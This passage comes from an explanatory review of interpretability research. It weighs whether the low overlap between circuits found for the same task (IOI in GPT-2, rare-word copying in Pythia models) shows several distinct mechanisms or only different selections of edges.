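The last two columns depend on the number of runs, so rows for different methods are only roughly comparable. Within Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.340 with the KL loss and by 0.064 with a loss that only rewards the right answer. The KL loss is stricter because it rewards matching the probabilities of all tokens, so presumably fewer circuits can satisfy it.

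The paper takes the small intersections as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is a strict test, since an edge that each run finds with 90% probability has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of them. DiscoGP's 20 circuits together used 6,560 edges, whereas 20 random circuits of the same size would cover about 15,000, so the searches repeatedly draw on a limited pool of edges.

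The small intersection still scored over 90% under zero ablation after Chen and colleagues reduced it to 11 edges. Three of those edges formed the small IOI circuit described earlier. When the researchers prohibited all three, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found one only when they split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names. These three edges are hard to replace on the usual mixture of prompts, though perhaps no edge is indispensable for every kind of prompt.

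### A counting argument and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits for one task. Suppose that each unit adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs, and that these effects simply add up. If no effect is larger than B, a circuit of n units shifts each output by at most nB in either direction. Divide that range into intervals of width δ. With D outputs to match, counted over all prompts, there are at most

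(⌈2nB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

combinations of intervals, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the number of possible circuits is larger than this, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, and none of their outputs then differ by more than δ. A stronger version of the condition guarantees two such circuits with little overlap.

The number of possible circuits depends heavily on the unit. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which allow about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of 78 components. With B = δ, this guarantees a near match for up to 20 outputs, such as the scores of two names on 10 prompts. The model's 32,491 edges allow about 10¹⁹¹⁸ circuits of 987 edges, which extends the guarantee to about 580 outputs, or 290 such prompts. Finer units therefore make it much easier for different selections to give nearly the same answers, whatever the model has learned.

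The units counted in the proof are the outputs of heads and MLP blocks, each switched on or off for all later components at once, whereas the experiments use edges. The proof also ignores normalisation and assumes that the effects of units add up almost exactly. That assumption is doubtful for circuits that leave out 97% of the edges, because removing one component changes what the later ones compute.

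A larger gap in the argument is that the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on the wrong answers. To get two faithful circuits, the proof separately assumes that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full model's, and that the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives that small changes don't alter it. The theorem makes it plausible that a faithful circuit has near-equivalents, but the evidence that real models have them comes from the experiments.

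### Rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* holds the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. They drew three sets of prompts for each band and for a mixed control, and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 15 circuits in each of five Pythia models.

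| Model | Edges in model | Share kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

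Two searches on the same band find circuits that differ substantially, and changing the band adds a much smaller, though statistically reliable, difference. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges recur in all three runs on a band, yet the circuits work equally well on each other's prompts. A researcher who ran only one search per band could easily mistake the variation between searches for evidence that the model handles rare words in a special way.

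The researchers also tested whether the edges found for only one band help that band specifically. They added the edges unique to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. In every model, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the band itself. Only 1% to 2% of these unique edges appeared in all three runs. But in the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

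Many heads in the common core are previous-token and induction heads, as expected for copying. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the edges also varied and still worked across bands, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. So the circuits are not fully interchangeable, even if they use the same method.

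### Where the two accounts conflict

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several competing mechanisms for one task, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that different circuits can be samples of a single mechanism. The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, so a strict intersection leaves out much of what the task needs in that model too. The core appears when the threshold is relaxed to include edges found in at least three of the five conditions. Part of the disagreement also comes from how the studies searched for circuits. One penalised shared edges and rewarded only the right answer, while the other used ACDC to match the model's full output.

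The two IOI circuits that share 4.1% of their edges share 64.2% of their nodes. Most of this node overlap comes from the circuits' size. They contain 67.7% and 73.0% of all the nodes, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

Coarser testing has a similar problem. The more lenient test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes. This restores many of the edges on which the circuits differ, so the test cannot show whether those differences matter.

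### Telling a different mechanism from a different selection

A low overlap becomes informative when it can be compared with a case where the answer is known, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes one. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. The model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

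Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different parts of the model. Removing the attention heads after the first layer had to impair copying but not the table, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers had to do the reverse. Six of ten models learned both rules and passed this check. The team then ran the same kind of search as before:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
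|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different runs | 0.789 | 0.999 of the original accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.211 | no benefit from rule-specific edges |

For circuits of these sizes, the expected overlap is 0.141. The circuits for the two rules thus overlap about as much as those from two ordinary DiscoGP runs on one task. Overlap alone cannot show whether two circuits use different mechanisms or only different selections of edges, but the transfer test did so in this experiment. The two rules were easy to separate because one depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks, and the test could miss a subtler difference.

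The paper also reports that when internal activations were swapped between prompts from different frequency bands, the four larger models followed the swapped-in target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. If it does, a swap would succeed regardless of how the model had found the answer.

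Testing circuits on each other's prompts does not help distinguish Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits, because both were trained on the same task and both solve it. A better test would use prompts on which two plausible methods give different answers, as Drori did with pairs of people of the same gender.

One could also test both circuits inside the full model. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though this removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either both circuits depend on some of those shared edges, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered correctly, the second circuit could be a real alternative. If it failed, the second circuit could not replace the first in the full model,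 even though it does the task perfectly in isolation.
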